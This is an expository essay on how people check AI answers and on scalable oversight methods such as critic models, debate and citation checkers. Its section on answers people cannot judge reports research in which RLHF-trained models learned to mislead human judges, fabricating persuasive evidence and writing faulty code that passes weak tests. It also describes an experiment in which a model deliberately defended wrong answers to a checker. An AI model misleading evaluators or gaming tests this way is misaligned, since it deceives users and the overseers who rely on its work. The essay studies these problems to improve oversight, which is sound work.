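Lawyers know how to look up court decisions, but in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin mention, a federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting decisions that an AI system had invented. Looking up the decisions would have revealed the problem. The case shows that training and a professional duty don't guarantee even a simple check. It can't show how often lawyers skip that check, because court records don't include the invented decisions that lawyers find and delete before filing. Opponents and judges also have a reason to look up the decisions in a filing, whereas an ordinary user's unchecked mistake may never be discovered.

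### What an unopened link does to trust

If few people open links, then links mostly affect people who see them without opening them. Li and Aral tested this effect in an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read AI-written search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, then rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy they were. Some participants saw references with the answers and others didn't. References raised trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend.

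Some of the references participants saw were valid, and others were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Both kinds raised trust by the same amount. The increase was larger among people with less education.

Ding and colleagues found that answers with links scored higher for trust than answers without, and that five links did no better than one. But answers with random links, which the software had taken from other participants' questions, scored lower than answers with relevant ones. They write in the abstract that links raised trust even when random, but the results in the main text don't clearly support this. In the comparison they report there, trust averaged 7.73 out of 10 for answers without links and 7.55 for answers whose random links participants had looked at, and the difference was not statistically significant.

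The larger, preregistered experiment by Li and Aral is better evidence that invalid references raise trust. The two results may also be compatible, if a quick look protects people against irrelevant sources but not against relevant-looking ones that don't contain the claim. A link taken from someone else's question about football looks wrong beside an answer about tax as soon as its address appears, but an invented reference can have a plausible title.

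A familiar publisher can make people less likely to open the cited page. Reeves reports that about a third of users feel no need to click through if they completely trust the source, and about the same share feel no need if they completely distrust it. Users who distrust the source have probably dismissed the answer already, so those who trust it are at greater risk. An official name doesn't guarantee that a citation is accurate, as GPT-5's results in CiteTrace showed.

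Other signals of reliability have similar problems. Li and Aral coloured parts of some answers to show how certain the AI was, and this lowered trust whether the certainty shown was high or low. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young chatbot users about labels such as "high confidence" or "85%". Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

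### Whether checking improves judgment

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer. Support for an answer reduces overreliance only if it makes people more suspicious of wrong answers in particular. A link that makes every answer more believable increases overreliance, although it also leads people to accept more right answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the share of links that people open. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and readers accept 70% of all answers when there are no links. They accept 14 wrong answers. Links raise acceptance to 80%, or 16 wrong answers, but a reader who opens the link catches the mistake three times in four. If readers open a share *q* of the links at random, the number of wrong answers they accept is:

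16 × (1 − 0.75*q*)

When readers open 1% of links, they accept 15.9 wrong answers, compared with 14 when there are no links. They have to open about one link in six to get back to 14. But with links they also accept 64 of the 80 right answers instead of 56. Whether that gain is worth about two more mistakes depends on how much harm a mistake does.

Whether people open links is related to their trust. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose links they had looked at. Seeing a bad link may have lowered their trust, but the researchers think that doubtful people are the ones who look. If they are right, people check answers they might have rejected anyway and leave convincing mistakes unchecked. Li and Aral, however, found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. Their participants may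 have clicked out of interest rather than suspicion.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that opening sources helps. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people given sources were more confident in their own answers. Those who verified the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI, but they still accepted some wrong answers. If participants chose whether to verify, those who did may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain part of their advantage.

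People are bad at telling right answers from wrong ones without checking them. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a short exchange with a chatbot about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the answers contained errors that a reader could find with a reference book. For example, the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

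Participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw an indication of the AI's confidence, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77. High confidence raised ratings about as much as being right did, even though the researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right.

Icons showing that the answer had sources made little difference. Answers with these icons had the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but no two designs differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. When participants then learned whether the answer was right, the designs no longer affected trust, and ratings of right and wrong answers diverged widely. This part of the experiment imitates a perfect check, and it shows that people readily change their minds when they see the correct answer.

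The experiment can't show whether sources help people who use them, because participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't click on anything. They also had no decision to make, so they had little reason to think hard. But many people treat real answers the same way, reading them once without opening any sources.

Better design can make checking easier. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted to see the exact passage behind a claim, and preferred a panel that opens within the answer to one that pops up over it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an earlier study by Warren and others, suggests that people engage more with sources when the evidence opens this way. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that warning users by highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led them to reject more correct answers.

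### When skipping the check is reasonable

A low rate of checking isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Nobody verifies everything a friend says about restaurants, and a person who opened every source would lose much of the time that the assistant saves. Checking is worthwhile when its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the mistake, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the time the check takes. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and a two-minute check catches 80% of the mistakes. The check is worth making only if an uncaught mistake would lose the user more than 2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 50 minutes. Checking the year a film came out wouldn't be worth it, but checking the maximum daily dose of a drug that can damage the liver plainly would be, even if only one answer in a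 thousand were wrong.

People seem to decide whether to check an answer partly by how much depends on it. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% said they double-check when the subject is important or the stakes are high, and 52.2% said they do so before passing information on. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with wrong answers from AI, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". This is quite a sensible rule for when to check, but it is mistaken if taken literally, because an answer isn't more likely to be true when little depends on it.

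Users have to guess *p*, and most of the evidence they have is misleading. References raise trust whether or not they are valid, and the participants who saw the labetalol answers could hardly tell the right dose from one five times as high. A user who underestimates *p* will skip checks that are worthwhile under the formula.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct a user's guess about how often the assistant is right. In the study by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of users said they had encountered false answers, and over half of those described poor quality as the main sign. A false answer that read well would not have stood out to them, so they would have remembered it as correct. Someone who never checks could believe for years that the assistant is almost always right.

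Frequent use may make people less likely to check. Reeves reports that about a quarter of people who use Google's AI Mode monthly finish their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. He calls this complacency, but it could also be that daily users have correctly learned which questions the assistant answers well, or that people who are easily satisfied use it more.

The formula also leaves out other people's losses. A user who saves two minutes by not checking may pass a mistake on to a patient, customer or reader who never saw the original answer and can't tell that a machine wrote it. The invented decisions cited in *Mata v. Avianca* wasted the time of a court that hadn't chosen to rely on them. Hospitals, law firms and publishers therefore have reason to require checks that an individual would skip, just as they require a second signature on some documents.

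An ordinary user can improve her estimate of *p* with little effort by checking a random sample of answers, as Bostrom suggested for oracles. If she reliably checks 30 answers chosen at random, including ones that look fine, and finds no mistake, she has good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. But this applies only to the kind of question she sampled, so a nurse who has checked 30 recipes still needs to check answers about drugs against the drug label.

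## Checking answers that are too long or too hard for a person to review

The nurse can check one dose against the label in a few minutes. If an assistant writes a dosing schedule for forty patients, she can check any entry but may not have time to check them all. If it recommends a dose for a patient with a rare enzyme disorder and cites three pharmacology papers, she may have time to read the papers but be unable to tell whether they support it. More time or more readers can solve the problem when an answer is too long, but an answer that is too hard needs a more skilled reader or a form that a less skilled reader can check.

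Some answers are both too long and too hard for a person to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a run in which a Claude model, working on the Riemann hypothesis, wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, or roughly 23 million words, and improved a partial result from 2020. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 1,550 hours, or 39 working weeks, to read it once, and few people could follow it. Mathematicians condensed the argument, and Lean checked a formal version.

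### Code review when output doubled

Code review shows what happens when there is more work than people can check, because the software records who looked at each change. Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a colleague can read before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

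| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

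People read more pull requests carefully, even though the percentage fell. If the earlier shares also hold for early 2025, then out of every 100 pull requests at that time, people commented on 39 and never reviewed 11. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025. People commented on about 65 of those 310 and never reviewed about 99, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review and to approve much of the rest quickly.

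Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Counting undone changes is also circular, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone undoes the change, and fewer people were checking the code.

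The company that He and colleagues studied paid for unlimited AI tools and is hardly typical, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and comments per thousand lines fell for both. At the company, by contrast, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers there had lowered their standard for all code.

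*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, reports that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also mentions a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review. Scientists face a milder form of this pressure. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 researchers in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

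### How much a spot check can find

A reader who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, two of them false, and she checks 20. The chance that both false claims are among the 180 she leaves alone is:

(180 × 179) ÷ (200 × 199) ≈ 0.81

So she finds a false claim only 19% of the time. With *n* checks, the chance of missing both is:

(200 − *n*)(199 − *n*) ÷ (200 × 199)

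The chance of missing both first drops below 5% at *n* = 155, so she has to check more than three quarters of the report to be 95% sure of finding at least one of the two.

If 20 of the 200 claims were false, the same 20 checks would find at least one of them 89% of the time. A spot check is therefore likely to reveal that a report is generally unreliable, but finding no errors in one is weak evidence that the whole report is free of them.

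These figures assume that she recognises every false claim she checks. If she recognises only three in four, she will miss both false claims about 6% of the time (0.25²), even if she checks all 200.

As with tests of code, well-chosen checks can find more mistakes than random ones. Suppose four of the forty patients on the schedule weigh less than 50 kg, and the assistant has given everyone a maximum of 4,000 mg, which is wrong for those four. Four entries picked at random would include a wrong one about 36% of the time, while checking the four lightest patients would find all of them. But a targeted check finds only the mistakes she thought of, and if it finds none, she still knows little about the other 36 entries.

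### Answers that people cannot judge

To train an assistant, developers often have people rate its outputs, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those ratings, and then train the assistant to produce outputs that get high predicted ratings. When raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, this can reward wrong answers that look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for such training. The researchers trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other to write programs. People then judged 250 outputs from each model before training and 250 from after, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the arguments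 had three minutes and could consult the story. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could write and run tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
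| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Because training rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, it learned to write programs that passed the three to five tests the students tried, even when the programs were faulty. Its faulty programs also became harder to read.

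The story task was hard partly because the stories were too long to read in the time allowed. They averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes around 15 minutes to read, and the judges had three minutes.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on the cause of the original result. It reports that, in the original code, the reward model never saw the story and the model in training saw so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model in training could therefore only learn to be persuasive, not correct. In a rerun that gave both models enough of the story, used a newer model and made smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original, it had stayed near 50%.

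Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how strong the effect is in realistic training. The programming result also has problems, because the experiment's code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The human judgments are still good evidence that people in a hurry accept well-argued wrong answers at high rates, but we can infer little from them about how much ordinary training adds to those rates, or about the much more capable assistants of late 2026.

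### Critic models

One remedy is a *critic*, a model that reads a question and an answer and comments on the mistakes it finds. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained one, called CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one.
2. They ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about the bugs, they could tell which critiques had found them.
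3. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and training then strengthened the kind of critique that ranked highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had called flawless.

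The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false and trivial ones. Contractors who started from the critic's comments and edited or deleted them caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. The test code always had a known bug in it, so the results don't show how often the critic would find fault with correct code.

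Critics are now widely used, as the 84% coverage at He and colleagues' company shows. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* said AI review helps with quality and speed, and some used it to decide which changes needed their own attention. Neither study measured what the automated reviewers missed.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

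*Prover–verifier training* changes how the answering model writes, whereas a critic leaves the answer as it is. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, is rewarded at some times for correct solutions that the verifier accepts and at others for wrong solutions that it accepts. Over several rounds, the verifier gets better at rejecting wrong solutions, and the prover learns to write correct solutions that a weaker reader can follow.

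Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models this way and found that the training also made solutions easier to check for people with limited time, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports. This is encouraging because those people had taken no part in the training.

As in the set-up Wen and colleagues used, a model learns to satisfy a weak judge. The main difference is that the trainers here know the right answers, so the prover meant to be correct gets no reward for a persuasive mistake, and the verifier is trained against deliberate deception. The method therefore suits problems whose answers someone can confirm, such as school mathematics. On a medical question with no agreed answer, the trainers would have to rely on human approval again.

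### Debate

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. The hope is that pointing out a mistake is easier than hiding one. The model arguing against the 200-claim report needs to name only one false claim and show the evidence against it, so the reader makes one check instead of 155. This works if the model finds the false claim and the reader can tell which side is right about it.

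Zhang and colleagues summarise experiments in which human and model judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes with the single model arose because it had obscured the relevant evidence. Ordinary users also usually have one assistant defending one answer, but they can ask another assistant to argue against it.

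McAleese and colleagues point out that most of this work used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Such judges lack time or access to the text, and they could settle a dispute by reading the right paragraph. The experiments are therefore better evidence about answers that are too long to review than about answers that are too hard, since a quotation from a pharmacology paper may not settle a dispute for someone who can't interpret it.

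Theorists have proved that some forms of debate let a fast program catch a false claim with only a few human judgments. According to Zhang and colleagues, those proofs treat the human judgments as correct by definition. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020), each person judged a single step of an argument. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

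### Automatic citation checkers

An automatic citation checker splits an answer into separate claims, fetches the page cited for each and asks a language model whether the page supports the claim. The judge in the CiteTrace audit did this on a large scale, and its grades agreed well with those of people. But it could not access many of the pages, and it rejected figures that a reader could have worked out from the cited page.

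Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a checker flags 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On the report with 200 claims, two of them false, it would flag about 12 on average, of which ten would be false alarms. If its misses are independent, it would flag at least one false claim 99% of the time and both 81% of the time. A reader who checked only the flagged claims would be more likely to find the false ones than if she checked 155 claims at random.

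This saving depends on how she treats the checker's verdicts. In an experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged the accuracy of sentences with help from a fact-checking model. When they saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than without help on the sentences the model got wrong. The sentences were ones on which the model was not very confident, where a person's own judgment should have been most useful. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result by Si and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's explanations made human fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing mistakes.

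A designer could show the relevant passage and withhold the verdict. The reader would have to compare the passage with the claim herself, which takes longer but keeps her from simply agreeing.

### When a weaker checker can succeed

Zhang and colleagues borrow from interactive proofs the idea of a weak checker who questions a powerful prover, and they allow for a human checker who makes mistakes. Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes one check, whatever the assistant replies, when the person carries out the check correctly. Let *c* be the smallest chance that she does carry it out correctly, and *a* the smallest chance that an honest assistant gives her what she needs for it. If these numbers are the same for every check and she accepts a claim only after it passes *n* checks, then:

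chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*a* × *c*)ⁿ

More checks lower the chance that a false claim passes, but they also lower the chance that a true claim passes, because someone may make a mistake in any of them. A review works only if some number of checks meets the reviewer's targets for both chances and fits within her time and attention.

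In one of their examples, an assistant claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements at random from a complete list of 100. If there is a single conflict, *q* is 0.99. If she compares the times correctly in 90% of cases, a false claim has up to a 0.991 chance of passing each check, and she needs 332 checks to bring its chance of passing all of them below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, with the same reliability, would miss the conflict 1% of the time, but the example allows her only 20 checks.

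Their other example is the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The user multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the second matrix and then by the first, and checks that multiplying the same column by the claimed product gives the same result. A wrong product passes this quick test at most half of the time. Under assumed values for human reliability, a wrong product passes five quick tests at most 3.3% of the time, but passes one full recalculation up to 6.2% of the time. The full recalculation is less reliable because a tired person makes more mistakes in a long calculation.

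The examples differ in how many of the possible checks would expose an error. A wrong entry in the matrix makes at least half of the possible random tests fail, while a conflict in the schedule shows up in only one of the 100 requirements. Long prose answers are mostly like the schedule, since checking page 5 won't reveal a false sentence on page 30.

Nobody has yet measured *a* and *c* with real reviewers. Zhang and colleagues say that an average success rate would not be enough, because an assistant could phrase its replies in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

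### Do the checker and the answerer make the same mistakes?

Critics, debate opponents and citation checkers all depend on much the same argument for letting a model do most of the checking:

1. The checker can examine every claim, which a person can't.
2. It flags most false claims and few true ones.
3. A person can settle each claim that it flags.
4. The claims it wrongly accepts are not especially likely to be the ones the answering model gets wrong.

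The first premise holds wherever the checker can reach the evidence. Developers can test the second on answers with known mistakes. The third fails for readers without the necessary skill, but it is reasonable for most citations and many bugs. The fourth is the weakest, because both models may have learned the same false belief from the same texts.

Suppose 5% of an assistant's claims are wrong. Let *s* be the share of these errors that every checker accepts because it has the same false belief, and suppose each checker independently misses 10% of the others. With *k* checkers, the share of claims that are wrong and unflagged is:

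0.05 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1ᵏ)

| Share of errors in common | One checker | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.75% | 2.5% |

As with tests that share the code's misunderstanding, adding more checkers does nothing about the errors they have in common.

There is good evidence that errors overlap. In the experiment on coding before testing, models caught fewer faults when they wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that language models acting as judges favour their own answers. Their own simulations offer a more direct test. One model answered multiple-choice questions and another questioned it, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set on many subjects. The table shows how often the checking model accepted the first answer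 unchanged. It leaves out a pair that gave only eight wrong answers.

| Questions | Answering and checking models | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
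| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, a smaller model from the same company was a useful checker, so models with a common origin don't always repeat each other's mistakes. On the harder questions, Claude Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval didn't help identify right answers. Gemini did better when checking GPT-5.5's answers, but 41% of the answers it accepted were still wrong. The comparison doesn't establish whether using a different company's model as the checker caused the improvement, because the answering model also changed.

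Zhang and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet to defend wrong answers on purpose. Claude Haiku accepted 6% of these, or 9% when they told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model. Haiku accepted 15% of the mistakes Sonnet had made by itself. The higher rate would be expected if a model's natural errors also look right to a related model. However, the 15% is only seven answers, and the questions Sonnet gets wrong are presumably harder to check than the rest.

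The same issue affects the results on CriticGPT. People had inserted most of the bugs, so the critic was not especially likely to share the misunderstanding behind them. The natural mistakes in the test had already been caught by a person. Neither set could include bugs that both the model and the people missed, which matter most when a critic replaces human review.

Even when an assistant and its checker are unrelated models, rewarding the assistant during training whenever the checker approves reinforces any errors the checker misses, as happened with the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a model's approval as evidence only if a limit on how often it passes false claims holds for every strategy the answering model could use. A proof checker meets this condition because it is sound, but a language model reading a web page does not.

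A checker from another company may help, as may one that sees the question but not the first model's reasoning. Evidence that neither model wrote is better. If both models give the maximum dose as 4,000 mg for every adult, a third model may well do the same, but a checker that has to quote the label will probably find the limit for patients under 50 kg.

### What a machine can take over

A machine can do the repetitive part of checking each kind of support, which leaves a person mostly to judge what she needs.

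| Support | A machine can | A person still has to |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Open each link it can reach, find the passage and compare it with the claim | Decide whether the source suits her question, and look at the flagged claims |
| Visible reasoning | Redo the arithmetic and flag contradictions or possible gaps | Decide whether the starting facts fit the case and whether a gap matters |
| Test suite | Run the tests, generate more inputs and point out surprising results | Confirm the expected results |
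| Proof | Check every step | Read the statement and look for a specification gap |

Some entries in the middle column are more trustworthy than others. Running a test or checking a proof is mechanical, but comparing a passage with a claim or looking for a gap in reasoning takes the judgment of a language model, whose mistakes may overlap with those of the model that wrote the answer. It makes sense to use human spot checks where a model's judgment is involved, including on claims the model did not flag, because only checks of unflagged claims can reveal what it misses.

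Organisations also have to decide which answers may go out without human review. Because the number of merged pull requests did not reveal the fall in human review, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how closely, deciding in advance which changes may skip review, and tracking the code that nobody reads.

The nurse could check her schedule for forty patients the same way. A program approved by the hospital's pharmacists can compute the label's limit from each recorded weight and list every entry that exceeds it, without relying on the assistant. She can then spend her time on the listed entries and on things the records may not contain, such as whether a patient took two tablets at home before coming in.
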